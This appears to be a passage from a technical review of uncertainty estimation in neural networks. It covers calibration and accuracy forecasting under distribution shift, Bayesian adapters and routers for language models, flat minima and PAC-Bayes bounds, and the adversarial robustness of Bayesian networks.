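Mean-field inference gave inconsistent results. It was the least accurate method on clean MNIST digits but gave the best probabilities once the digits were heavily rotated or moved. Its median calibration error was 0.064 on CIFAR-10, worse than temperature scaling, and 0.254 on the advertising data. Ovadia and colleagues could not get it to work well on ImageNet. They also tried putting a distribution on only the last layer's weights, which requires much less computation. On CIFAR-10 this gave a median calibration error of about 0.135, no better than using no distribution.

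Ensembles have done worse in some later work. *Assessing Uncertainty Estimation Methods for 3D Image Segmentation under Distribution Shifts* (Javanbakhat, Hasan and Lippert, 2024) tested networks trained to outline organs and tumours in medical scans. The test scans were shifted by adding noise, rotating them, blanking out rectangles, or switching from CT to MRI. The paper reports that the 20 members of its ensemble were too alike to give reliable uncertainty estimates across these shifts, and recommends methods that sample several peaks of the posterior. But separately trained networks should also reach separate peaks, so the number of peaks a method can reach in principle does not explain the difference.

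The evaluation partly tested whether entropy is high on shifted scans, which is a different standard from calibration. If a network still outlines organs correctly in slightly noisy scans, high entropy on those scans means it is poorly calibrated.

### Ensembles and larger networks

An ensemble of ten has ten times as many weights as one member, so its better calibration might be due to size rather than averaging. Ovadia and colleagues checked this by doubling the number of filters in their single networks and dropout networks. The wider networks were neither more accurate nor better calibrated under medium and strong shifts.

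In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe and colleagues (2022) compared ensembles with larger single networks of similar accuracy on familiar data, and found that the single networks could match the ensembles' accuracy and uncertainty under shift. An ensemble's performance on shifted data depended mostly on its performance on familiar data, and the diversity of its members did not contribute meaningfully to the quality of its uncertainty.

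The two findings are compatible. Abe and colleagues' claim concerns single networks that are as accurate as an ensemble, and doubling the width of a small network does not necessarily make it that accurate. An ensemble can still be the easiest way to reach that accuracy, and Ovadia and colleagues obtained most of the benefit with only five members. But if an equally accurate single network does as well under shift, the ensemble's good results are not evidence that variation in the weights caused them.

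### Ranking answers by uncertainty

A selective predictor answers some inputs and passes the rest to a person. Its coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and its risk is its error rate on the inputs it answers. The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage.

Suppose a model classifies ten images and we sort them from lowest to highest entropy. The first four answers are right, the fifth is wrong, the next two are right, and the last three are wrong. At 40% coverage the risk is 0. At 70% it is one error in seven, or 14%, and at full coverage it is 40%. If entropy were unrelated to errors, the expected risk would be 40% at every coverage. There are 24 pairs of one wrong and one right answer, and the wrong answer has the higher entropy in 22 of them, so the AUROC is 22/24, or 0.92.

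Hofman and colleagues summarise a curve of this kind by its area, using the average loss instead of the error rate. They rank inputs by total uncertainty under the evaluation loss, which minimises this area if the model's averaged probabilities are correct. Those probabilities may be wrong under shift, so the ranking is no longer guaranteed to be the best.

The curve depends only on the order of the inputs, so an overconfident model such as Model B can have a perfect curve. Using the model, however, requires choosing a threshold, often from familiar data. If the models answer only when their confidence is at least 0.8, Model B answers every image and gets 40% wrong, while Model A answers none. Choosing a good threshold therefore requires either calibration or some labelled data from the new distribution.

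Temperature scaling cannot improve the ranking in a two-class problem, because dividing every logit by the same positive constant leaves the order of the confidences unchanged. With more classes, the order can change. Averaging the predictions of sampled networks can improve the ranking if the networks disagree more on the inputs they get wrong. Ovadia and colleagues found that the image predictions of ensembles and dropout were more accurate than those of other methods at high confidence. This is useful to someone with a fixed threshold, but it is not clean evidence of a better ranking, because when a method is less confident overall, fewer of its predictions pass the same threshold. The methods would need to be compared at the same coverage.

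In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications*, Saran, Ghanbari and Ohler (2026) trained a mean-field Bayesian network to predict which of 27 proteins bind to a given RNA sequence, then used uncertainty to filter its predictions. They measured uncertainty as the standard deviation of the predicted probability across sampled networks, not as predictive entropy. Keeping only predictions with a standard deviation below 0.1 retained 65% of them. Average precision, which measures how well a class's true members rank above other sequences, rose in 20 of the 27 classes, but its mean rose only from 0.20 to 0.22.

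The filter also removed more of the rare proteins, keeping 57% of the true sequences from the five smallest classes and 68% from the five largest. The lower average risk therefore came partly from answering less often about the classes with the least training data. Saran and colleagues recommend a separate threshold for each class when missing a rare protein would have serious consequences. They did not compare the filter with one based on a single network's confidence, so their results do not show that the distribution over weights produced the gain.

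Most of Saran and colleagues' other experiments changed the training data and left the test inputs alone. In one, they swapped half the labels in two of six classes of simulated DNA sequence. Accuracy on clean test sequences fell from about 95% to just under 80%. For the Bayesian network, the median score rose about 90-fold on the two affected classes and 9-fold on the other four. The score also rose most on the affected classes for dropout and a deep ensemble. It was therefore a reasonable guide to where the errors were, although label noise is aleatoric and would not increase disagreement under a well-specified posterior. Saran and colleagues think the networks had fitted the wrong labels.

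In another task, identifying cell types, Monte Carlo dropout had a median score of 0.14 to 0.22 on balanced data, although it classified 98% to 99% of the cells correctly. A threshold of 0.1 would therefore have rejected more than half of the cells, almost all of them correctly classified. The highest scores still tended to fall on the misclassified cells, so a threshold set for this task could have worked well.

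Networks trained on human RNA were also applied to eight coronavirus genomes. The median uncertainty score rose from 0.0004 to 0.17 for the Bayesian network, from 0.002 to 0.15 for the ensemble, and from 0.00001 to 0.12 for dropout. Dropout best separated viral from human sequences, with an AUROC of 0.89 against 0.87 for the Bayesian network and 0.84 for the ensemble, even though its median score rose least in absolute terms. The viral sequences have no binding labels, so this test cannot show whether the uncertain predictions were wrong.

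### Forecasts from confidence

Someone who deploys a classifier usually has plenty of unlabelled inputs from the new setting and wants to know how accurate the classifier will be there. The obvious forecast is its average confidence on those inputs, which would be 62% for Model A and 90% for Model B. This forecast is reliable only if the model is calibrated on the new data, at least on average.

Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, found that average confidence is usually too optimistic, but that the change in it is informative. Their method, difference of confidences, subtracts the fall in average confidence from the accuracy on familiar data:

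$$\text{forecast} = \text{familiar accuracy} - (\text{familiar confidence} - \text{new confidence}).$$

Suppose Model B was 90% accurate on familiar data, with an average confidence of 0.95. Its confidence then fell by 5 points under the shift, so its forecast accuracy is 85%, far above the true 60%. The method assumes that the model is overconfident by the same amount before and after the shift, but here its overconfidence grew from 5 points to 30.

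Average thresholded confidence (ATC) counts uncertain inputs instead of averaging their confidence. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, introduced it. With entropy as the score, it works as follows:

1. Compute the predictive entropy of each labelled validation example from the familiar distribution.
2. Choose a threshold such that the share of examples above it equals the model's error rate on them. With 80 errors in 1,000 examples, the threshold lies just below the 80th highest entropy.
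3. Compute the entropy of each unlabelled example from the new distribution. The share above the threshold is the forecast error rate. If 350 of 1,000 examples are above it, the forecast accuracy is 65%.

The number of examples above the threshold has to match the number of errors, but they don't have to be the examples that the model gets wrong. ATC relies on the two numbers continuing to match after the shift. If Model B's threshold is between 0.33 and 0.63 bits, ATC forecasts an accuracy of exactly 60%. Model A has an entropy of 0.96 bits on every image, so ATC would forecast either 0% or 100%, and average confidence would work much better.

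Garg and colleagues compared the methods on images and text. The table gives the average absolute error of the forecasts, in percentage points, after temperature scaling. ATC uses entropy as its score. Disagreement between two networks is another forecasting method, covered below.

| Shift | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corruptions | 11.9 | 11.1 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
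| ImageNet, newly collected or redrawn images | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, corruptions | 8.5 | 7.9 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Living things, new subtypes | 26.1 | 25.7 | 23.5 | 11.4 |

ATC was the most accurate method in all these cases. Each forecast used a single ordinary network, except the disagreement forecasts, which need two. Predictive entropy can therefore forecast accuracy well without a distribution over the weights. Calibration on familiar data still helps, as temperature scaling reduced the error of the average-confidence forecast from 18.1 to 6.0 points on the newly collected or redrawn ImageNet images.

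The test images in the last row belong to the same broad classes as the training images but show subtypes that were absent from training, such as a new breed within a known class of animal. Errors of 11 to 26 points are too large for most decisions about whether to deploy a model.

### When thresholding works

Garg and colleagues also analyse a simple two-class problem in which ATC is exactly right. One feature of each input determines the class, and a second, misleading feature tends to match it. A linear classifier uses both features. The shift changes how often the misleading feature matches the class.

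In a numerical version, a logit is positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong. When the misleading feature matches the class, the logits lie between 4 and 10, so every answer is right. When it doesn't match, they are spread evenly between $-2$ and 4, so a third of the answers are wrong. Logits near 0 give high entropy. The entropy threshold that matches this error rate corresponds to a distance of 1 from zero, because a third of the mismatched inputs have logits between $-1$ and 1.

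The threshold misses the confident errors between $-2$ and $-1$, but it includes an equal number of correct answers between 0 and 1, so the totals match however common mismatches are. If 10% of inputs are mismatched, the forecast and true error rates are both 3.3%; at 90%, both are 30%.

A different shift breaks this balance. Suppose the reliable feature has a smaller range, and the mismatched logits run only from $-2$ to 0.5. Then 80% of the mismatched answers are wrong, but only 60% lie within 1 of zero. With 90% of inputs mismatched, ATC forecasts an error rate of 54% when the true rate is 72%. We could not tell from the unlabelled data which kind of shift had broken the link between entropy and errors.

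### Why no forecast works for every shift

Garg and colleagues prove that this limitation is general. Even if we know the familiar distribution $p_s(x, y)$ and the new input distribution $p_t(x)$ exactly, we can identify an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data only if these distributions and our assumptions about the shift together determine the new relation between inputs and labels, $p_t(y \mid x)$. In general, forecasting accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best possible classifier for the new data.

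A medical test shows the problem. The test is positive for 90% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones, and a classifier calls every patient with a positive result sick. In the original clinic half of the patients are sick, so 60% of results are positive and the classifier is 80% accurate. In a new clinic, 84% of results are positive. There are two natural explanations:

- Covariate shift: a positive result means the same as before, so 75% of patients with one are sick, and 87.5% of patients with a negative result are healthy. Accuracy falls to 77%.
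- Label shift: the test behaves the same on sick and healthy patients, but 90% of patients are now sick. Accuracy rises to 88%.

Both explanations produce exactly the same unlabelled results, so a forecasting method that is right under one explanation must be wrong under the other. Better inference over the network's weights does not help, because it does not supply the missing information about the world.

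Under covariate shift, reweighting the familiar examples by $p_t(x)/p_s(x)$ identifies the accuracy on the new data if every new input could also have occurred in the familiar data. Severe corruptions can violate this condition because they produce images with no counterpart in the familiar data.

### Forecasts from disagreement

Jiang and colleagues (2021) proposed estimating the error rate from how often two separately trained networks choose different classes. At a given input, let $q_k$ be the share of such networks that choose class $k$. Two random networks disagree with probability

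$$1 - \sum_k q_k^2 .$$

Suppose the shares are calibrated, meaning that among inputs with these shares, the correct label is class $k$ a fraction $q_k$ of the time. A randomly chosen network is then right with probability $\sum_k q_k^2$, so its error rate equals the disagreement rate. If 80% of the networks choose class 1 and 20% choose class 2, both rates are 32%.

Disagreement forecasts the error rate only if the calibration holds on the shifted data. If the correct label on such inputs is class 1 only half the time, the disagreement rate is still 32% but the error rate is 50%. If all the networks make the same mistake, they don't disagree, so the forecast is zero errors. This may explain why the forecast is off by 17.9 points on Amazon reviews in the table. The networks there started from the same pretrained language model, so they may have shared many mistakes.

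Baek and colleagues (2022) use disagreement without requiring it to equal the error rate. For some shifts, when the accuracy of many networks on shifted data is plotted against their accuracy on familiar data, the points lie close to a straight line after a standard rescaling. Baek and colleagues found that plotting the rates at which pairs of these networks agree also gives a line, with nearly the same slope and intercept. Measuring agreement needs no labels, so one can fit the line to agreement and use it to forecast accuracy on the shifted data.

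Suppose, leaving out the rescaling, that one pair of networks agrees on 90% of familiar inputs and 70% of shifted ones, while another pair agrees on 80% and 55%. The line through these points has a slope of 1.5, so a network that is 86% accurate on familiar data is predicted to be 64% accurate on shifted data. This method requires several networks and assumes that accuracy and agreement follow the same line. Because it corrects disagreement using the trend across many networks, it can work even if every pair agrees too often.

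### Bayesian adapters and routers in language models

Sampling all the weights of a large language model requires too much computation, so recent methods put a distribution on a small part of the model. Laplace-LoRA (Yang and colleagues, 2023) fits a Laplace approximation to a low-rank adapter after ordinary fine-tuning. BLoB (Wang and colleagues, 2024) learns the means and variances of the adapter's weights during fine-tuning, much as Bayes by Backprop does for a small network. Both groups fine-tuned a model on one set of multiple-choice questions, tested it on others, and reported better calibration than with ordinary fine-tuning.

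Uncertainty can also be added to the router of a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of the model has many small subnetworks, called experts, and the router chooses a few of them for each piece of text. *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (Li, 2025) does this in a model with 3 billion weights, fine-tuned to answer elementary science questions. Some versions put a distribution on the router's weights, while others put one directly on the scores it gives the experts.

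The best version learned a Gaussian over the expert scores that allows them to vary together. On familiar questions, it reduced the calibration error by more than 94% without losing accuracy. Adding the same small amount of noise to the router's input also changed its choice of experts less. The average overlap between the experts chosen before and after the noise rose from 0.65 to 0.90, on a scale from 0 to 1.

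Li used the entropy of the model's answer and the variance inside the router to tell medical exam questions from the familiar science questions. These tests measured detection of shifted questions, not calibration or the ranking of errors. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Router | Entropy of the answer | Variance inside the router |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.762 | none |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.793 | 0.786 |
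| Independent Gaussian scores | 0.844 | 0.835 |
| Dependent Gaussian scores | 0.853 | 0.844 |

The entropy of the final answer was a better detector when the router was made uncertain. The router's own variance was slightly worse than this entropy in every case, so someone using such a model would lose little by monitoring only its predictions.

These AUROCs do not show whether entropy was higher on the medical questions the model got wrong than on those it got right. The AUROC would be 1 if every medical question had higher entropy than every science question, even if the model had the same entropy on its right and wrong medical answers.

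The choice of baselines also limits what the calibration result shows. Li compared the Bayesian routers with the ordinary router and with one that samples experts at a fixed temperature, which improved calibration but reduced accuracy. Li did not include temperature scaling of the final answer, which leaves accuracy unchanged, as a baseline. In Ovadia and colleagues' tests, temperature scaling was enough to give good calibration on familiar data, so it might achieve part of the 94% reduction without any distribution over the router.

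## Flat regions of weight space and robustness to changed inputs

A network with a broad weight posterior can fit its training data with many different weights. Some researchers regard this as a good sign, because a network that tolerates changes to its weights might also tolerate changes to its inputs. *Promoting Ensemble Diversity with Interactive Bayesian Distributional Robustness for Fine-tuning Foundation Models* (2025), for example, says that broad minima of the loss make networks more robust to differences between the training and test sets. The original argument, however, was about new examples from the same distribution as the training data.

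### Imprecise weights and short descriptions

Hinton and van Camp (1993), in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, imagine a sender who has the inputs and the correct outputs, and a receiver who has only the inputs. The sender transmits a network's weights, followed by corrections to its outputs. By the minimum description length principle, the best network needs the fewest bits in total. An imprecise weight takes fewer bits to send but makes the corrections larger.

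Hinton and van Camp show that the number of bits needed to send a noisy weight is the KL divergence of its posterior from its prior. With a prior of $N(0,1)$ and a posterior mean of 1, a weight takes 6.6 bits if its posterior standard deviation is 0.01, 3.3 bits if 0.1, and 1.2 bits if 0.5. Adding the expected size of the corrections gives an objective of the same form as that of mean-field inference.

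In *Flat Minima*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) define a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space where the error stays low and almost constant. It corresponds to a broad posterior peak that holds a lot of probability. Their algorithm looks for weights surrounded by a large box within which the network's outputs barely change. In a test with 200 noisy training points, ten ordinary networks had test error rates 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points above that of the best possible classifier. For ten networks trained with the new algorithm, the gap was at most 0.25 points.

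The test points in that experiment came from the same distribution as the training points. Another experiment came closer to testing a distribution shift, because networks trained on German stock-market data from 1966 to 1972 made predictions for 1973 to 1990. The algorithm again did better than competing methods, but this is weak evidence because there were only 24 training examples, all from one market.

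The algorithm measures changes in the output only at the training inputs. A weight attached to a pixel that is black in every training image can therefore take any value without affecting the box, which makes its direction perfectly flat. Yet weights like these made HMC inaccurate on noisy images.

### A PAC-Bayes bound

PAC-Bayes theory turns the argument for broad distributions into a guarantee. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, starts with a list of $M$ networks, fixed before anyone sees the data. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every network on the list has an error rate of at most

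$$\text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(M/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

The term $\ln M$ is the price of using the data to choose among $M$ networks. For continuous weights the list is infinite, so PAC-Bayes bounds replace $\ln M$ with a KL divergence. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, use a bound that implies, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for all distributions $Q$ at once,

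$$e(Q) \;\le\; \hat e(Q) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\Vert\, P) + \ln(n/\delta)}{2(n-1)}} .$$

- $P$ is a distribution over the weights that does not depend on the training data.
- $Q$ is any other distribution over the weights, such as the weight posterior, and may depend on the data.
- $\hat e(Q)$ is the error rate on the training data, averaged over networks drawn from $Q$.
- $e(Q)$ is the expected error rate of those networks on a new example from the same distribution as the training data.
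- $n$ is the number of training examples, which must be independent, and $\delta$ is the probability that an unlucky training set makes the bound fail.

Flatness helps because $Q$ can be broad without raising $\hat e(Q)$. Suppose that 1,000 weights each have a prior of $N(0,1)$ and a posterior mean of 1, with $n = 60{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$. The square-root term is 0.20 if the posterior standard deviations are 0.01, but only 0.08 if they are 0.5. If the loss rises steeply around the mean, however, the broader $Q$ will include many networks with high loss, and $\hat e(Q)$ will rise by more than the square-root term falls.

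The bound applies to networks drawn at random from $Q$, not to their averaged prediction. In a two-class problem, a majority vote is wrong on an input only if at least half the networks are wrong on it, so the vote's error rate is at most $2e(Q)$.

Dziugaite and Roy minimised such a bound for networks with far more weights than training examples. On a two-class version of MNIST, they obtained upper bounds on the error of 16% to 22%, while the error measured on held-out data was around 3%. According to *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026), the best bounds for neural networks are still much weaker than estimates from held-out data.

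The larger limitation for robustness is that $e(Q)$ measures error only on inputs from the same distribution as the training data. Every term on the right-hand side comes from the training data and the two distributions over weights. If the training photographs are clean, the bound has the same value whether the network later classifies clean photographs or blurred ones, but it is guaranteed to hold only for the clean ones.

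Extending the guarantee to shifted data requires information about the shift. *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (2026) adds terms for the difference between the old and new distributions, including one based on disagreement under the posterior. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) reweights the training examples by an estimate of the density ratio $p_t(x)/p_s(x)$. The gap between the true error on new data and the reweighted training error then has one part from errors in the estimated ratio and another from the finite sample. A broad posterior can tighten the bound on the sampling part but does not correct the estimated ratio.

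### Input changes as weight changes

The usual intuition for why flatness should help under shift treats a change in the data as a small move in weight space. *ZENITH* (2026) gives a current version. If the test loss at the trained weights $w^*$ equals the training loss at nearby weights $w^* + \Delta$, then to second order it exceeds the minimum training loss by

$$\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top H \Delta \;\le\; \tfrac12\,\lambda_{\max}\lVert \Delta \rVert^2 ,$$

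where $H$ is the Hessian of the training loss and $\lambda_{\max}$ is its largest eigenvalue, a common measure of sharpness. For a displacement of length 0.1, the penalty is at most 0.02 if $\lambda_{\max} = 4$ and at most 2 if $\lambda_{\max} = 400$.

This argument assumes that the training and test losses have almost the same curvature. *ZENITH* justifies the assumption by taking both datasets from one distribution, so that justification does not apply to a real distribution shift. For example, blurring every test image could reshape the loss surface instead of just moving it.

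In the first layer, though, there is an exact link between input changes and weight changes. Let $W$ be the matrix of first-layer weights, $x$ an input other than zero, and $d$ a change to it. Since $x^\top x = \lVert x\rVert^2$,

$$W(x+d) = Wx + Wd\,\frac{x^\top x}{\lVert x\rVert^2} = (W + D)\,x, \qquad D = \frac{W d\, x^\top}{\lVert x\rVert^2} .$$

Changing the input by $d$ has the same effect on the rest of the network as changing the weights by $D$. The size of $D$, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is $\lVert Wd\rVert/\lVert x\rVert$. If the prediction at $x$ stayed the same under every weight change up to size $r$, it would also stay the same under every input change with $\lVert Wd\rVert \le r\lVert x\rVert$.

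Tolerance of random weight noise is a much weaker property. Each row of $D$ is a multiple of $x^\top$, so $D$ has rank one and the entire change is aligned with the input. Random noise points in all directions, and most of it has no effect at $x$. For a neuron with $N$ inputs, random weight noise of length $r$ typically changes the total input by about $r\lVert x\rVert/\sqrt N$, while a row of $D$ with the same length changes it by $r\lVert x\rVert$. For a CIFAR-10 image, the effect of $D$ is about 55 times larger, the same ratio as between the worst input change and a random one.

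$D$ also differs from one input to the next. For a neuron with weights $(2, 1)$, an input change of $d = (0.5, 0)$ always raises the total by 1. The equivalent weight change is $(0.12, 0.16)$ at $x = (3, 4)$ and $(0.16, -0.12)$ at $x = (4, -3)$. Using the first weight change at $(4, -3)$ leaves the total unchanged, because $0.12 \times 4 - 0.16 \times 3 = 0$.

Flatness describes the average training loss when all examples share the same weight change, but an adversary can choose a different $d$, and so a different $D$, for each image. A weight change that ruins the prediction for one image in 50,000 may hardly affect the average loss. Even a flatness measure based on the worst weight change can therefore miss such a change.

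Some systematic corruptions are equivalent to a single weight change for all images. Adding the same $d$ to every input is equivalent to adding $Wd$ to the biases, and a blur that turns $x$ into $Bx$ is equivalent to replacing $W$ with $WB$. But each of these weight changes is specific and often large, so random noise in the weights is very unlikely to include it. Tolerance of the noise is therefore little evidence of tolerance of the corruption.

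### Rescaling and measures of sharpness

Sharpness also depends on how the weights are scaled. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, point out that rescaling a ReLU network's layers can change the curvature of the loss without changing the function. In the $a \cdot b$ example, with the loss $(ab-2)^2/2$ at $x = 1$, the largest curvature at a minimum is $a^2 + b^2$, which is 4 for $a = b = \sqrt2$ and about 400 for $a = 20$ and $b = 0.1$. Both networks compute $2x$, so they are equally robust to any change in the input.

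Dinh and colleagues prove that a ReLU network with one hidden layer can be made arbitrarily sharp in this way, provided its Hessian is not zero. Measuring flatness by volume does not help, because the region of equivalent weights has infinite volume around every minimum with non-zero weights in both layers. They trace the problem to the original Bayesian arguments, which relied on the KL divergence. Unlike flatness, the KL divergence does not depend on the choice of coordinates.

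One response is that trained networks rarely have such lopsided weights. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) describes the counterexamples as pathological. It cites Jiang and colleagues' comparison of more than 40 complexity measures, in which sharpness was among the best predictors of performance on new data.

Other researchers changed the measure of sharpness so that rescaling the weights doesn't affect it. Kwon and colleagues (2021) proposed adaptive sharpness, which perturbs each weight in proportion to its size. In the $a \cdot b$ example, this multiplies the curvature in the direction of $a$, which is $b^2$, by $a^2$, and the curvature in the direction of $b$, which is $a^2$, by $b^2$. Both become $(ab)^2$, which is 4 for every pair with a product of 2. Liang, Petzka, Tsuzuku and their colleagues proposed related measures based on the Fisher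 information, the trace of the Hessian and PAC-Bayes theory, respectively.

Adaptive sharpness still depends on a classifier's confidence. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) note in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* that once a classifier makes no training errors, scaling up its weights drives the loss and the adaptive sharpness towards zero. In a model with a single weight, raising the logit of a correctly classified example from 5 to 10 reduces the adaptive curvature about 37-fold. An overconfident classifier can therefore have lower adaptive sharpness than a calibrated one that predicts the same classes. Dividing the logits by their spread across the classes removes this effect.

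### Sharpness and accuracy under shift

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested whether adaptive sharpness predicts the accuracy of modern networks, both on data from the training distribution and under distribution shift. They measured sharpness with and without normalised logits.

The first comparison covered 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet with different settings. They were tested on standard ImageNet images and on shifted sets of sketches, artistic renditions and difficult photographs. When sharpness was measured with normalised logits, it did not predict which networks performed better. Without normalisation, the flattest networks tended to have the highest error on both the standard and the shifted images.

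They then examined 72 versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on a very large collection of images and captions. All but the base model had been trained further on ImageNet. Sharpness did not predict which versions were most accurate on ordinary ImageNet images, and the flatter versions were consistently less accurate on the three shifted sets.

Andriushchenko and colleagues suggest that the learning rate explains the CLIP result. A high learning rate tends to lead to flatter minima, but it also changes more of the features that CLIP learned in pretraining, and those features made the model robust. When training starts from scratch, there are no such features to lose, so a high learning rate can help. The relation between sharpness and robustness therefore depends on how the network reached its minimum.

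A test on language used 50 copies of BERT that differed only in the random seed for their fine-tuning. All the copies were about equally accurate on familiar sentences, but their error rates on one kind of unfamiliar sentence ranged from about 45% to 95%. Sharpness hardly correlated with these error rates.

The most favourable results came from residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, where sharper networks had higher error on clean images, but only among networks trained with the same kind of data augmentation. The relation was even less clear on corrupted images.

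A simple model suggests why the right measure of sharpness depends on the data, even without a shift. The model is a linear predictor with coefficients $\beta_i = u_i v_i$, each a product of two weights, as in the $a \cdot b$ example. With a suitable scaling, average sharpness equals $\sum_i |\beta_i|$, while worst-case sharpness equals $\max_i |\beta_i|$. A low sum is a good sign when only a few inputs matter, but a low maximum is a better sign when many inputs matter about equally.

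These experiments examined the weight space around individual trained networks, not Bayesian posteriors. The results are most relevant to the Laplace approximation, which calculates its variances from the curvature at one minimum. A posterior sampled with HMC can also be broad because it covers many separate minima, and sharpness at any one minimum does not measure that spread.

Results from 2025 are divided. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) found that weight decay, data augmentation and even SAM, a training method designed to find flat minima, often led to sharper ones. The sharper networks could also be more accurate, better calibrated and more robust. In simple classification problems, tightening the boundary between the classes could increase sharpness even when the network generalised perfectly. In those cases, sharpness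 reflected the function the network had to learn rather than memorisation of its training data.

*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) is more favourable, reporting that augmentations that densely fill the neighbourhood of an image lead to flat regions and greater robustness to corruption, adversarial changes and new domains, whereas sparse augmentations give little protection. For diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, the theory in *Understanding Flatness in Generative Models* (2025) also links flatter minima to greater tolerance of changes in the data distribution.

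Flatness need not be the cause of the augmentation result. Training on many altered copies of an image directly makes a network robust to input changes. By the first-layer identity, it also makes the network robust to the corresponding weight changes $D$, so flatness in those directions would be a by-product. A network that is flat because it has many redundant weights has not had this training.

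### A theorem about adversarial inputs

There is a separate argument that averaging over a broad posterior protects against adversarial inputs. Many attacks use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which points in the direction of the fastest increase. Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, prove that under idealised conditions this gradient averages to zero over the posterior at almost every input in the data distribution. The proof assumes that the data lie on a smooth surface within the space of all possible inputs, and goes as follows:

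1. With unlimited data and enough weights, every fully trained network has zero loss everywhere on the surface.
2. The loss therefore does not change along the surface, and any remaining gradient points directly away from it.
3. For each network, there is another that agrees with it on the surface but has the opposite gradient at the chosen input.
4. Both fit the data equally well, so with an uninformative prior they have the same posterior probability, and their gradients cancel.

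In the earlier classifier with logit $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the untested weight $w_2$ is as likely to be positive as negative. Any one network can be sensitive to $x_2$, but the average slope of the logit in that direction is zero.

Carbone and colleagues state that their result assumes abundant data, an overparametrised network, the true posterior, an uninformative prior and gradient-based attacks. They still expect considerable protection in practice, and suggest that high accuracy may be a good sign of robustness in a Bayesian network.

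A zero gradient also describes only the effect of very small changes. Suppose a ReLU neuron has a total input of 1 on a familiar image and an untested weight with distribution $N(0,1)$ on a pixel that is normally black. The average slope with respect to that pixel is zero. The neuron's average output is 1.004 if the pixel rises to 0.5, but 1.40 if it rises to 2. Untested weights can therefore cancel in the theorem and still harm predictions on corrupted images.

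### Tests of the theorem's predictions

Carbone and colleagues supported the theorem with experiments in which networks sampled with HMC kept 96% to 97% accuracy on attacked MNIST digits. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022) also reported strong robustness. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, examined the code and found errors that had made the attacks ineffective. With the errors corrected, HMC's accuracy under the stronger attack was about 2%. They do not dispute the theorem.

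Feng and colleagues also trained their own networks and tested them with standard attacks. The table gives the accuracy of a four-layer convolutional network before and after the stronger attack.

| Method | MNIST, clean | MNIST, attacked | Fashion-MNIST, clean | Fashion-MNIST, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 99.3% | 0.6% | 92.3% | 6.7% |
| Mean-field inference | 99.2% | 0.6% | 92.6% | 5.5% |
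| Monte Carlo dropout | 99.4% | 0.5% | 93.0% | 5.4% |
| Ordinary network | 99.3% | 1.1% | 92.3% | 8.0% |

The Bayesian networks were no more robust than the ordinary one, and there was no significant difference with smaller input changes either. High accuracy on clean images did not indicate robustness. On CIFAR-10, where Feng and colleagues used the approximate methods but not HMC, accuracy fell from about 94% to about 5%.

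At least for these networks and datasets, the results refute the expectation that the protection would largely hold outside the theorem's ideal conditions. They do not contradict the theorem itself, because real networks do not meet those conditions. Training sets are finite, Gaussian priors are not completely uninformative, and even HMC gives only a limited number of samples.

Predictive uncertainty could still be useful if it flagged the attacked images. Feng and colleagues tested this on equal numbers of clean and attacked images. They rejected the most uncertain images first and averaged the accuracy on the rest over all rejection rates. A perfect detector would score 87.5%, a random one 50% and the worst possible one 12.5%. Against attacks designed to produce confident errors, HMC scored 60% on MNIST and 41% on Fashion-MNIST, while the approximate methods scored between 18% and 29%.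 HMC could therefore still detect attacks on MNIST slightly better than chance, but the approximate methods were more confident about the attacked images than about the clean ones.

Attacks also defeated the detection of unfamiliar inputs. Without an attack, all the methods' uncertainty separated MNIST digits from pictures of clothing well, with scores of about 84%. After small changes to the clothing pictures, the scores fell to 47% for HMC and to 15–20% for the approximate methods, which now rejected the digits before the clothing.
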